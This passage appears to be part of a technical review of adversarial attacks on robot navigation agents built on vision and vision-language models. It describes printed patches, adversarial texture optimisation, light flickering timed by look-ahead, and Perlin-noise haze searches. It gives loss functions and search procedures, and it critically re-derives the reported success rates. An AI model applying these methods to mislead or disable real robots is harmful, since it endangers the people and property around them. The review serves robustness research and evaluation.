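| Chair | 100% | 100% | 83.33% |
| Sofa | 100% | 100% | 78.57% |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 75.00% | 56.25% |
| Average | 94.85% | 84.44% | 72.46% |

The patch hid the television in 98% of views, yet the agent still reached it in 60% of episodes. Recolouring hid it in 85% of views and caused no failures. This may be because a single detection is enough to put the television on the map. If misses in different frames were independent, the chance of at least one detection in 50 frames would be about 56% with the patch and almost 100% with recolouring. The close match with the measured success rates is partly luck, because 50 is an arbitrary number and neighbouring frames are not independent. But the calculation shows why a detection test can greatly overstate the harm to a robot that sees the object in many frames.

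The patch also made successful searches longer. SPL for the television fell from 63.03% to 14.81%, much more than the success rate. The average efficiency of successful routes, which is SPL divided by the success rate, dropped from 63% to 25%, so the agent travelled roughly four times the shortest distance to reach a patched television. On the bed, the patch caused no additional failures but lowered SPL from 55.83% to 46.44%.

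Almost all of the damage from recolouring came from the plant, where it lowered the success rate more than the patch did. On the other five objects, recolouring lowered the success rate by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 20.62 for the patch.

The sample was probably smaller than the paper suggests. Chen and colleagues describe 100 episodes per object, but their figures of 93.75% and 78.57% match 15 out of 16 and 11 out of 14. If there were 16 episodes with the plant, the patch's effect of 31.25 points came from five of them. The navigation tests also did not include a random-texture patch, so part of the drop may come from covering some of the object.

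Habitat cannot render transparent materials, which, according to Chen and colleagues, makes the patch more visible in the simulator's images. The drop in success therefore came from a more conspicuous patch than the one they designed.

### Optimising over random transformations

Chen and colleagues suggest printing the patch on transparent film with a laser printer. An ordinary laser printer has no white toner, so the film can darken the surface behind it but not brighten it. Most of the pattern would disappear on the black screen of a switched-off television. The formula for transparency allows the patch to brighten the surface as well.

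The standard way to prepare a pattern for such changes comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Their method, Expectation over Transformation, looks for a texture x′ that maximises

E over t ∼ T of [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original texture, y is the label the attacker wants, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in brightness, from a chosen range T. The distance d measures how different the altered object looks, and λ sets how much weight that difference gets. In each round, the program draws new transformations and averages their gradients, much as the attack on HAMT combined several views of the sofa.

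For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed for any rotation, brightness between half and double the original, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour. They included the colour errors because the printer reproduced colours inaccurately. They then photographed each object 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and gave it another wrong label in 16. It labelled a baseball as an espresso in 59 and gave it another wrong label in 31. It recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

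These results show that a printed pattern can remain effective despite large changes in view and lighting, but only if conditions are similar to those in the chosen range T used to design it. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee outside that range. Their camera distance varied from 2.5 to 3.0 units, so the largest distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. A robot that approaches an object from 5 metres to 1 metre changes its distance by a factor of five. The attacker can widen the range, but this generally requires a more visible pattern.

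The method also optimises an average, so the pattern may still fail from some angles. The classifier recognised the altered baseball in 10 of the 100 photographs. If a robot took 20 independent looks at it, the chance of at least one correct label would be 88%. Repeated looks are a serious problem for an attacker who wants to hide an object from a searching robot. They help an attacker who only has to trigger one wrong stop, as in the attack on HAMT, because each look is another chance to succeed.

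### Distance, blur and glare

When a camera with a 90-degree field of view takes a picture 640 pixels wide, a 30-centimetre patch straight ahead is about 96 pixels wide at 1 metre and 24 at 4 metres, so fine detail disappears as the robot moves away. If the robot turns at 60 degrees per second with an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the picture smears by about 7 pixels. This smear hardly matters at 1 metre, but at 4 metres it is more than a quarter of the patch's width.

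Athalye and colleagues did not include motion blur. They varied the brightness of the whole picture, but glare from a window may wash out only part of a glossy patch. An attacker could add both effects to the random transformations. Chen and colleagues optimised over different views but do not describe simulating blur, camera noise or printing errors.

As in the attack on HAMT, a robot that turns away may also see the pattern from angles the attacker did not sample. *Tex3D* gives extra weight to the frames that most affect the robot's behaviour. Letting the robot move during the optimisation, as Lee and colleagues did, would also help.

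### Printed patches on real robots

No one appears to have published a test of a printed pattern without text on a mobile robot guided by a VLM or a vision-language-action model. Researchers have tried signs with readable words on real robots, but those work through a different mechanism. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 records of attacks up to August 2026 and listed physical realisability among the open challenges.

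The real-world evidence comes mostly from robot arms. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the largest effect. The researchers mounted an 18-centimetre printed square in the workspace of an arm controlled by OpenVLA-7B. Over 50 trials per condition, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. These drops are far too large to be chance, but the comparison was with normal operation, so part of the effect may come from having any large, unfamiliar square in the picture. An overhead camera filmed the patch almost straight on, which avoids most of the changes in distance and angle that a navigation robot's movement would cause.

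Printed patches can also redirect an arm, though less reliably. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026), a patch on the wall made an arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials. The researchers accounted for changes of perspective and calibrated the colours when optimising the patch, and they updated the attack based on the positions the robot reached. A simpler attack succeeded in 4 of 15 trials. With so few trials, a difference this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so the test does not establish that the updates helped. The evidence for the redirection itself is stronger, because the arm completed the bee task every time without the attack.

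Two other studies of robot arms give less detail. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a real arm failed in every attacked run, even though the attacker had no access to its model, but describes the test as qualitative. It also notes that a real robot's smoothed movements can partly compensate for wrong decisions. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) found that two printed patches disrupted a real robot's tasks. In its simulations, moving the same patch to another object shifted the disruption to that object, so an attacker would not need to compute a new patch for each one.

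An attack tested on a real robot may still use a digital patch. *PASA-KV* (2026) tested its attack on a physical arm but inserted the patch digitally into the camera image, so the experiment did not test the effects of printing or lighting. *PhysPatch* (2025), which targets VLMs used for driving, printed its patches and photographed them in 10 real scenes. It reports higher success rates than for older attacks, but still photographs don't capture motion blur or how each decision changes the next view.

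*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes the closest test on a mobile robot. The researchers placed a printed patch on the floor along the route of a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Seeing the patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, go straight or stop, depending on the attacker's choice. The robot used a laser scanner and a small image network that took 84-by-84-pixel pictures, rather than a VLM. The attacker had also tampered with the robot's training so that it would react to such patches. Misleading a robot with an untampered model is harder, because the attacker has to find a weakness that training left by accident.

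## Indoor lighting as an attack

A patch attack requires leaving a printed object where people may notice it, but few people would question a lamp that is slightly brighter than usual. In a November 2025 preprint, since listed at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, Li and six co-authors tested whether indoor light alone can make a simulated agent fail. They searched for the one brightness that most disrupted a run and, in a second attack, switched the light on and off while the agent moved. Together, the two attacks made the agent SPOC fail in 96% of the object searches it had solved in normal light, and the agent FLaRe in 53%. Chance may explain much of the result for fixed brightness, but rapid switching clearly harmed SPOC.

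### Two agents with different encoders

Both agents are trained policies for household robots. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained the SPOC network to imitate the shortest routes to objects in computer-generated houses. SPOC receives images from two colour cameras, without depth data, and chooses among 20 small actions, such as driving 20 centimetres or turning by 6 or 30 degrees. Its image encoder is SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. SPOC's perception therefore comes from a VLM, although later layers turn the embeddings directly into actions without labelling anything.

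Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) built *FLaRe* by taking a modified SPOC and improving it through trial and error in the simulator. Their version uses DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, and a separate text encoder. So FLaRe's results show how light affects a trained navigation agent, but they provide little evidence about VLMs.

Li does not say which encoder the tested copy of SPOC had. The percentages for one task imply that it solved 80 to 82 of 200 episodes (40 to 41%) in normal light. That is much closer to the 40.5% that Ehsani and colleagues report for SPOC with SigLIP than to the 34.0% they report with DINOv2, so the SPOC results probably concern a VLM's encoder.

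The tests used three tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. Object search is ordinary object-goal navigation, the fetch task also requires the agent to pick the object up, and the room-visit task requires it to enter every room. Without an attack, the published success rates for these tasks, in that order, are 55.0%, 14.0% and 40.5% for SPOC, and 85.0%, 66.9% and 70.4% for FLaRe.

### A pilot test with 21 brightness levels

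Li first ran SPOC on 200 object searches at each brightness from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.1. The success rate rose and fell without a clear trend, and differed by almost ten percentage points between the best and worst brightness levels. Li concludes that even moderate changes in light can affect navigation.

However, SPOC can produce such differences without any change in the light. It picks each action at random from the probabilities it has computed, and its software varies the colours, blur and cropping of every camera picture, even during tests. If a search that SPOC has solved once had a 20% chance of failing on a repeat, the success rate over 200 searches would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and the best and worst of 21 runs would typically differ by about 9 points. The paper reports no repeated runs at a single brightness, so it is unclear whether the light contributed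 to the gap.

The pilot also suggests that some other light remained in the simulated rooms when brightness was set to 0. An agent that relies entirely on cameras would hardly find anything in a completely dark house, yet SPOC's success rate at 0 was within ten points of its best.

### Searching for the worst brightness

The first attack keeps the light constant for a whole run and looks for the brightness that does the most damage. It measures damage with this loss:

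J = Σₜ (t / T) · ‖pₜ − G‖

Here pₜ is the agent's position at step t, G is the goal's position, and T is the number of steps in the run. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. The weight t/T grows from almost 0 to 1, so distance from the goal counts more late in the run, when the agent has little chance left to correct itself.

For example, suppose an agent is 4, 3 and 1 metres from the goal after each of three steps. The weights are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the loss is 4.3. If the distances are 4, 5 and 6 metres, the loss is 10.7. Because the loss is a sum over steps, it also grows when the agent takes more steps.

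In each round, the attacker runs the episode twice, once with the light 0.05 brighter than the current level and once with it 0.05 dimmer. The attacker then usually moves to whichever level gave the larger loss, but occasionally chooses the other to avoid getting stuck. The light level must stay between 0 and 1.5. The search ends when the agent fails or after a set number of rounds.

Although Li calls the attack black-box, the attacker has to know where the goal is, track the agent's position throughout, and make it repeat the same task from the same starting point many times. The loss also requires a single destination, which the room-visit task lacks, and the paper does not explain what the attacker used instead.

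### Switching the light at the worst moment

The second attack takes the brightness found by the first and switches the light between that level and off. At each step, the attacker works out what the agent would do next if the light stayed as it is and what it would do if the light switched. The attacker then compares the angle β between the agent's heading and a straight line to the goal in the two cases, and switches the light if

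β(switched) > β(unchanged)

Suppose SPOC is facing 20 degrees away from the goal with the light on. With the light still on, it would turn 6 degrees towards the goal and end up 14 degrees off. With the light off, it would turn 30 degrees away and end up 50 degrees off, so the attacker turns the light off. The rule considers only the next step and ignores walls, so it can count a correct turn as an error when the agent has to turn away from the goal to get through a door.

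This attack needs much more access than the search. The attacker has to know the agent's heading and find out how it would react to a picture it has not yet taken. In a simulator, the program can render both pictures and query the model with each. In a real building, the attacker would probably need a copy of the agent, including its memory of the run so far, and an accurate 3D model of the rooms.

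### The reported success rates

Li compared the two attacks with a random brightness, drawn once per episode, and with wall textures optimised by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most harmful patterns. The texture attack is a black-box adaptation of the patch method of Chen and colleagues. It changes walls instead of objects and does without gradients, so the comparison does not show that light is more harmful than their original patches. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in its usual sense:

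| Task | Random brightness | Optimised wall textures | Fixed brightness, searched | Search plus switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, object search | 23.23% | 54.90% | 60.38% | 96.23% |
| SPOC, fetch | 75.00% | 87.50% | 100% | 100% |
| SPOC, room visits | 23.75% | 50.62% | 52.44% | 70.73% |
| FLaRe, object search | 12.20% | 37.57% | 47.27% | 52.73% |
| FLaRe, fetch | 17.27% | 53.98% | 68.81% | 93.58% |
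| FLaRe, room visits | 15.08% | 45.53% | 57.48% | 74.80% |

### Why the effect of fixed brightness is uncertain

The paper gives no counts, but its rounded percentages suggest them. For SPOC's object search, 23.23% fits 23 of 99 episodes, 54.90% fits 56 of 102, and 60.38% fits 64 of 106. If these inferences are right, SPOC solved 99, 102 and 106 of the same 200 searches in three runs under normal light. More searches probably changed outcome between runs than the totals show, because new successes offset new failures.

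If an agent sometimes fails by chance, repeated tries inflate the attack success rate. Random brightness gets one try per episode, while the search gets two per round, and Li does not state the number of rounds. If every try had the same independent 23.23% chance of causing a failure, three random brightness levels would break 55% of SPOC's object searches and four would break 65%. The full method reached 60.38%. For FLaRe, five tries at 12.20% each would give 48%, about the same as the method's 47.27%. Real episodes differ in how easily they are broken, so later random tries would succeed less often, and matching the search would take more tries than these estimates suggest. Still, a fair control would give random brightness as many tries as the search, and the paper does not include one.

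As printed, the algorithm can count an attack as successful even when the light is unchanged. Suppose the first round moves the brightness from 1.00 to 1.05. The second round then tests 1.10 and 1.00, the original level. If SPOC happens to fail at 1.00, the attack counts as a success.

When Li reduced the step from 0.05 to 0.01, the attack still made 51% to 54% of SPOC's object searches fail. With such small steps, the light stays close to its normal level unless the attack runs for dozens of rounds. Li tried nine combinations of step size and brightness range on this task and used the best one in the main results. The average over all nine was 56%, only about one point above the result for wall textures.

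The choice of loss also seems to matter little. When the researchers replaced the loss with the distance at the end of the run, the attack success rate for FLaRe's object search fell from 47.27% to 46.71%. These percentages fit 78 of 165 and 78 of 167 episodes, so both versions probably caused the same number of searches to fail.

The fetch results for SPOC are the weakest of all. The three ASRs, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, fit 18, 21 and 24 of 24 episodes. Ehsani and colleagues used 172 fetch episodes and reported success in 14.0% of them, which is also 24. (Li lists 200 episodes for fetching and 172 for room visits, apparently swapping the two.) If all 172 episodes were equally difficult, an agent that succeeds 14% of the time would fail 86% of its earlier successes when it repeated them in unchanged light. An ASR of 75% with random brightness is therefore no evidence that the light did any harm.

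None of this proves that fixed brightness is harmless. Ehsani and colleagues attribute most of SPOC's failures to not recognising objects. Giving it the correct detections raised its success rate in object search from 55% to 85%. An agent that already struggles to recognise its target could easily do worse in poor light. Repeated runs at the chosen brightness and at the normal one would show whether fixed brightness is harmful.

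### Why rapid switching is more convincing

The researchers appear to have tried switching only on episodes that the search had not already broken. For SPOC's fetch task, where the search broke everything, the average length of an episode is exactly the same with and without switching, 367.97 steps. In SPOC's object search, 42 of the 106 solved episodes would then have been left, and all of them had survived every run of the search. The following counts of further failures again come from working backwards from the percentages:

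| Switching pattern | SPOC, object search (42 left) | FLaRe, object search (87 left) | FLaRe, fetch (34 left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Two switches | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| Three switches | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Unlimited switches, random times | 27 | 1 | 6 |
| Unlimited switches, chosen times | 38 | 9 | 27 |

The "random times" pattern has the same number of switches per episode as "chosen times". For SPOC's object search, one to three switches raised the overall ASR only to between 63% and 65%. Unlimited switching made most of the remaining episodes fail. All the patterns seem to have had one attempt at the same 42 episodes, so the number of tries cannot explain the gap between 3 and 38, or even between 3 and 27. The flickering itself must have harmed SPOC. It also nearly doubled the average episode length, from 131 steps with fixed brightness to 234.

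Most of this effect did not depend on timing. Switching the light at random moments broke 27 of the 42 episodes, and choosing the moments broke 11 more. Those 11 may not all be due to the light, because SPOC draws its actions at random and the look-ahead compares one draw with the light on to one with it off. If the agent carries out the action the attacker examined, the attacker can pick the worse of two draws at every step, which would lead SPOC astray even if the light did not affect its actions. If the agent draws a new action after the switch, the attacker loses this advantage. Li does not say which happened.

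Flickering lights hardly affected FLaRe when it only had to find an object. When it also had to pick the object up, a single switch made half of the remaining episodes fail, more than many switches at random times did. If the light starts on, one switch leaves it off for the rest of the run, so FLaRe may need good light to grasp things but not to find them. In FLaRe's object search, two switches were less effective than one, contrary to the paper's general claim that more switches always help the attacker.

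SPOC and FLaRe differ in both their encoders and their training, so the difference in their results does not show that VLM encoders are especially sensitive to flickering. Hu and colleagues point out that agents trained purely by imitation often fail to recover from situations missing from their training data, and FLaRe had practised on its own for millions of steps. Both agents also keep earlier observations in memory, so alternating bright and dim images affect later decisions. Ehsani and colleagues trained versions of SPOC with SigLIP, DINOv2 and CLIP on the same tasks. Repeating the attack on these versions would show how much its effect depends on the encoder.

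### Is light more realistic than odd textures?

Li's objection to artificial textures does not apply to light, which changes in every building. There is good reason to test fixed brightness, because a robot will encounter dim and bright rooms without anyone planting an object or intending harm. However, the study's evidence is weakest for fixed brightness.

The strongest results come from a light that may change at any step, which is far from ordinary household use. The paper does not report how many times the light switched in an average run. People in the room would probably notice such flickering sooner than an unusual pattern on a sofa. One to three switches better match how people use lights, and in SPOC's object search they added only three to five failures to those from the search.

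An attacker could still disrupt SPOC without the demanding look-ahead by switching the lighting at random times. This requires no knowledge of the robot's position, heading or goal, so someone who had taken control of a smart lamp could do it remotely. A robot working at night in an empty building would be an easier target, since nobody would be there to object. Random switching would stop the robot from finishing its task but would not let the attacker choose where it goes.

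These results come from simulation, where one light brightens or dims the whole scene. Real rooms have windows and several lamps, so switching one lamp usually changes only part of the picture. A real camera also adjusts its exposure, which would cancel much of a steady change in brightness but not a sudden one, because adjusting takes a moment. Fixed brightness may therefore do less harm to a real robot than to a simulated one, while flickering could do more or less depending on how quickly the camera adjusts.

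Normal indoor light does not seem to stop these agents. Ehsani and colleagues tested SPOC in a real six-room apartment and list changes in light among the difficulties it faced there. SPOC found its target in 50% of searches, close to its rate in simulation. Hu and colleagues tested FLaRe in a real apartment with the same model of robot, and it succeeded in 17 of 18 searches (94.4%). Neither team varied the light on purpose, so these results do not show how much worse the light would have to get before the robots failed.

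### Other evidence on light

In *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-following agents on simulated robots with realistic bodies. They attribute the agents' lower performance partly to variation in lighting, along with a restricted view, collisions and falls. This supports the idea that lighting matters even without an attacker, though the result concerns navigation as a whole rather than VLM encoders alone.

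For a direct test of VLMs, *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) changed the light in ordinary photographs by computer and compared random lighting with lighting optimised to mislead:

| Model | Original light | Random light | Optimised light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.60 | 69.04 | 63.73 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.10 | 69.19 | 61.60 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.20 | 66.37 | 53.93 |
| BLIP-2 (with EVA-CLIP) | 74.96 | 69.50 | 62.01 |

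Random changes in lighting lowered the VLMs' scores by about 3 to 10 points, and lighting optimised for an attack lowered them by about 11 to 16. For LLaVA-1.5, random lighting alone caused almost two thirds as much loss as optimised lighting. The study used several light sources, which can light a picture unevenly, whereas Li varied only the overall brightness. Uneven light may be the greater danger to a navigation robot, because it can hide one object and leave the rest of the room clear.

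An attacker can produce uneven light in a real room with a spotlight. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) optimised a spotlight to disrupt vision-language-action models that control robots handling objects. They report that it reduced the success rate to zero without access to the models' internals. A robot arm usually works in one small area, which a spotlight can cover throughout the task. A navigation robot would soon drive out of the beam, so the attacker would have to light a place it must pass or an object it must recognise.

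## Haze-like disturbance of the camera view: trained and prompted agents compared

Painted furniture, patches and lamps change the room that the camera films. The AdvNav attack changes the pictures after the camera has taken them, which is less realistic. But Li and Jiang, who published AdvNav in July 2026 in a paper for the ACM Multimedia conference, made a comparison that the other studies lack. They used the same attack on HAMT, which was trained for navigation, and on MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose VLM to choose every move. HAMT failed in 49.70% of the episodes it normally solves. MapGPT failed in 65.96% with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V. The gap between HAMT and MapGPT is too large to be chance with GPT-4V, but less certain with Qwen3-VL.

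### A pattern like dirt on the lens

AdvNav adds the same pattern to every picture the agent takes during an episode. The pattern is Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that graphics programs use for clouds and smoke. To make it, a program lays a coarse grid over the picture and picks a random direction at each corner. Brightness rises from the corner in that direction and falls in the opposite one. At each pixel, the program blends the values from the four nearest corners. The result has broad light and dark areas without sharp edges.

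This smoothness helps the attacker because a few parameters describe the whole pattern, which makes it practical to search by trial and error. A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers, far too many to search that way. Broad patches also survive when software shrinks or smooths a picture, which removes much of the fine grain of ordinary camera noise.

Li and Jiang limit how much each pixel can change, but they do not give the limit. They report that their altered pictures look more like the originals than pictures with three simpler disturbances do. They measure this with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Without knowing the limit, it is hard to tell whether a person would call the view slightly hazy or badly fogged.

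### Scoring a pattern by what the agent does

Because the attacker has no gradients, the search has to try patterns and score the agent's behaviour. One score measures how much worse the route became:

G = λ · Norm(ΔNE) − (1 − λ) · Norm(ΔSPL)

ΔNE and ΔSPL are the changes in navigation error (the agent's final distance from the goal) and SPL. Norm brings the two to a similar scale, and λ is 0.5, so both count equally. A harmful pattern raises navigation error and lowers SPL, each of which raises G.

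Many R2R routes are short, and the agent can only jump between fixed viewpoints. G therefore often stays at zero until a pattern is strong enough to change the route, which gives the search nothing to improve on. A second score measures how close the agent came to a wrong move:

R = Σₜ (z_wrong − z_correct)

At each step t, z_correct is the probability the agent gives to the correct move, and z_wrong is the probability it gives to the most likely wrong one. Suppose HAMT gives the correct hallway 70% and the bedroom 20%, so the step adds −0.50 to R. With a pattern over the picture, the probabilities become 55% and 40%, and the step adds −0.15. HAMT still takes the hallway and G stays at zero, but R is 0.35 higher, so the search keeps the pattern and builds on it.

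In each round of the search, the program tests ten patterns by adding each one to the disturbance built up so far and running the whole episode. If any pattern makes the agent leave the correct route, the program keeps the one that raises G most. Otherwise it keeps the one that raises R most. If none of the ten helps, the program leaves the disturbance unchanged and subtracts patterns in the next round instead of adding them.

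The program also uses the ranking to generate new patterns. It mixes the parameters of the two best patterns, changes some at random, and replaces duplicates with new random patterns. It runs a separate search of up to 20 rounds for each instruction. For HAMT, a round took about 32 seconds on one consumer graphics card, and the average search took less than four minutes.

### Haze and grain against a black patch

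For comparison, Li and Jiang searched for the most harmful version of three simpler disturbances: a brightness shift over the whole picture, a black patch of fixed size that the search could move, and Gaussian noise, which looks like camera grain. They gave every method the same budget of tries. The table shows the attack success rate in its usual sense:

| Disturbance | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
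|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.67% | 48.60% | 55.26% |
| Black patch | 38.74% | 17.78% | 27.40% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.10% | 58.76% | 76.92% |
| AdvNav | 49.70% | 65.96% | 87.30% |

AdvNav also changed the average SPL and the final distance from the goal:

| Agent | Instructions | SPL | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT | 2,349 | 57.69% to 29.35% | 3.94 m to 6.05 m |
| MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | 165 | 61.12% to 18.00% | 3.82 m to 6.17 m |
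| MapGPT with GPT-4V | 165 | 39.91% to 4.71% | 5.35 m to 7.39 m |

SPL fell by 49%, 71% and 88% of its original value, close to the three attack success rates. The attack therefore lowered SPL mainly by making episodes fail and did little to lengthen the paths in successful ones.

The simpler disturbances ranked differently for the two agents, which is more surprising than AdvNav's lead. The black patch was much worse for HAMT than brightness or grain, but it was the mildest disturbance of all for MapGPT. Li and Jiang suggest that the two kinds of agent have different visual weak points but do not test why. A VLM may be able to work out the scene from what the patch leaves visible, because its training included many photographs with partly blocked views. HAMT's encoder reduces each picture to a single embedding, and a black square may push that embedding outside the range covered in training.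 The paper does not give the size of the patch or the limits on brightness and grain, which makes the contrast harder to interpret.

### Are prompted agents really more fragile?

The paper gives only percentages, but the counts can be worked out from the rounded figures. All four rates for HAMT fit the same number of clean successes, 1,487 of 2,349, and the rates are also consistent building by building. AdvNav would then have broken 739 of these episodes. In one building it broke every episode that HAMT normally solves, but the percentages there fit only six episodes.

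The same arithmetic gives a different number of clean successes for every attack on MapGPT. With Qwen3-VL, the rates fit 107 successes out of 165 for the brightness shift, 90 for the black patch, 97 for Gaussian noise and 94 for AdvNav. With GPT-4V, they fit 76 for the brightness shift, 73 for the patch, 63 for AdvNav and either 65 or 78 for Gaussian noise.

The clean SPL figures do not match AdvNav's counts either. SPL cannot exceed the success rate, so an SPL of 61.12% requires at least 101 successes out of 165, and 39.91% requires at least 66. Li and Jiang apparently took the clean SPL from different runs than those in which they counted AdvNav's successes. With 94 successes, Qwen3-VL's clean SPL could be at most 57%, so the reported drop to 18.00% is at least four points too large.

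Variation in MapGPT's answers from one run to the next may explain some of the spread, but probably not all of it. Even if every episode were a coin toss, the highest and lowest of four runs over the same 165 instructions would typically differ by about 13 successes, and the Qwen3-VL counts differ by 17. The researchers more likely drew a new sample of instructions for some of the tests. They seem to have done this with HAMT, which should get the same result whenever it repeats the same instructions. Some of its smaller tests fit 89 clean successes out of 165, and others fit 94.

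The MapGPT columns may compare attacks on different instructions, in which case small gaps mean little. AdvNav's rate has a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points with Qwen3-VL (62 out of 94) and about 8 with GPT-4V (55 out of 63). Its lead over Gaussian noise could be due to chance with either model, so an attacker may do almost as well against MapGPT with that noise. The black patch is clearly weaker than brightness, trailing it by 31 points with one model and 28 with the other.

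On samples of 165 instructions like MapGPT's, HAMT failed in 47% to 48% of the episodes it normally solves. Its failure rate differs from Qwen3-VL's by about 18 points and from GPT-4V's by about 39, and both differences are larger than sampling error would explain.

Repeated trials could still inflate the results for MapGPT, whose model may vary its answers. *MapGPT* describes an earlier prompted agent, DiscussNav, that improves its choices by combining five answers to the same question, which would help only if the answers varied. Li and Jiang probably used both VLMs as online services, since Qwen3-VL's 32 billion parameters would fit on their 16-gigabyte card only after heavy compression. They do not mention any setting that would keep the answers constant. If MapGPT failed by chance in 10% of repeat runs, a single round of ten candidates would break about 65% of episodes, almost exactly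 the rate for Qwen3-VL.

The black patch gives some idea of how much of AdvNav's success could be due to chance. Its search had the same budget, so frequent chance failures would have raised its success rate too, yet it reached only 17.78% with Qwen3-VL and 27.40% with GPT-4V. If all of those failures were due to chance, 18 out of 100 episodes with Qwen3-VL would have failed anyway, and AdvNav would have caused 48 of the other 82 to fail, or 59%. For GPT-4V, the same calculation gives 83%.

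With GPT-4V, that is still far above HAMT's rate, but with Qwen3-VL the remaining gap of about 10 points could be sampling error. The calculation also assumes that the patch search used its full budget. If the search stopped early after settling on a position, it would have had fewer chances to succeed by luck. Running MapGPT 20 times on each instruction without any disturbance would show how much luck contributed.

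Even if both gaps are real, they concern two models in one prompting system. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and is the weaker navigator, so it may have only narrowly solved some episodes, which a slight disturbance could then make it fail. Qwen3-VL solved more episodes and lost a smaller share of them, which would fit this explanation, but two models are too few to establish it.

### How much the attacker has to know

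Even this black-box search requires information that an outsider would rarely have. The attacker needs the action probabilities, the final navigation scores and, to compute R, the correct move at every step.

The action probabilities contribute most to the attack's strength. In a test on 94 episodes that HAMT completed without the attack, the full method caused 45 to fail and a random search caused 22. A search guided only by the action probabilities (R) caused 43 failures, and one guided only by where the robot goes (G) caused 29. An attacker who could watch the robot's movements but not read its probabilities would therefore cause only seven more failures than random search.

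MapGPT prompts the VLM to reply with the letter of one option, and Li and Jiang do not explain how they got these probabilities for the other options. If they had none for GPT-4V, the search must have relied on the route alone, and the 87.30% would be even more remarkable, or due more to luck.

Real dust also differs from these patterns because it stays the same from one errand to the next, whereas AdvNav computes a new disturbance for every instruction. The paper does not test whether a pattern found for one instruction works on others. An attacker who stuck a translucent film on the lens would have to change it before each errand. The closest test kept the shape of the noise fixed and let the search adjust only its strength. With five randomly chosen shapes, HAMT failed in 27% to 34% of the episodes it normally solves.

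More computing power would not help the attack much. Li and Jiang tried 10 to 25 rounds with 6 to 12 candidates, and the attack success rate on HAMT levelled off at about 47%. With 20 rounds, 12 candidates did slightly worse than 10 (38 episodes against 42), so luck in the search can change the result by a few episodes.

### Losses that need no attacker

Robots encounter dirty lenses, dim corridors and blurred frames in everyday use, and several benchmarks measure how much these conditions reduce performance, without searching for the worst case. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested seven navigation agents under eight colour-camera faults, such as lens flare, splashes on the lens, poor focus and frames that go black. They set the severity of each fault at 0.5 or 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Flare, splashes and poor focus lowered success rates by only 6% to 7% on average.

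Darkness and missing frames did more damage, especially to agents that navigate by colour images alone. In low light with sensor noise, the success rate fell by about 29% on R2R for NaVid, a VLM trained further for navigation, and by 31% for PSL, which searches for objects. When frames went black at random, it fell by between 22% and 27% for NaVid, its successor Uni-NaVid and PSL. It fell by 15% for ETPNav, which also uses depth data, and did not fall for L3MVN, another agent with a depth camera. It is not clear whether all these figures are percentage points or shares of the normal success rate.

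A black circle in the middle of every picture, imitating a smudge, reduced the performance of NaVid and Uni-NaVid by about 13% each on RxR. Like MapGPT, NaVid therefore lost less performance from a blocked view than from a disturbance of the whole picture. This suggests that the pattern depends more on the VLM than on the prompting, although the two losses come from different datasets and both disturbances reduced PSL's performance about equally.

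For each agent, Jiang and colleagues averaged the share of its normal success rate that it kept under each fault. On RxR, NaVid kept 62% and Uni-NaVid 64%, so NaVid lost well over a third of its successes to faults that nobody had tuned against it. VLFM kept 94%, the most of any agent, although it relies on BLIP-2, a VLM that deliberately altered pictures mislead easily. VLFM uses BLIP-2 only to judge which unexplored area looks most promising, and it draws its map from depth data. Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's stability to this separation and to BLIP-2's broad training. An agent's vulnerability to such faults may therefore depend more on how it uses a VLM than on whether it has one.

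HAMT copes fairly well with ordinary image faults. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (2025) reports success rates on R2R of 62.58% in low light, 59.13% with motion blur and 55.21% with poor focus. In other studies, HAMT scores between 63% and 66% on clean images from unfamiliar buildings, so low light probably lowered its success rate very little and poor focus lowered it by perhaps 8 to 11 points. Of the five faults tested, low light was the least harmful and speckle noise the most. The small effect of low light agrees with Li and Jiang's finding that even a brightness shift chosen to do harm turned fewer than 8% of HAMT's successes into failures.

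*FlowDec* (2026) tested continuously moving agents and also found that changes in brightness and blur had little effect, while fog, snow and Gaussian noise caused much larger drops in performance. It attributes this to the training pictures, which include many dim and blurred views but almost no fog or heavy noise. AdvNav's haze would be just as unfamiliar to HAMT. The explanation fits MapGPT less well. General-purpose VLMs have learned from photographs taken in every kind of light, yet brightness shifts made MapGPT fail about half of the tasks it had otherwise completed.

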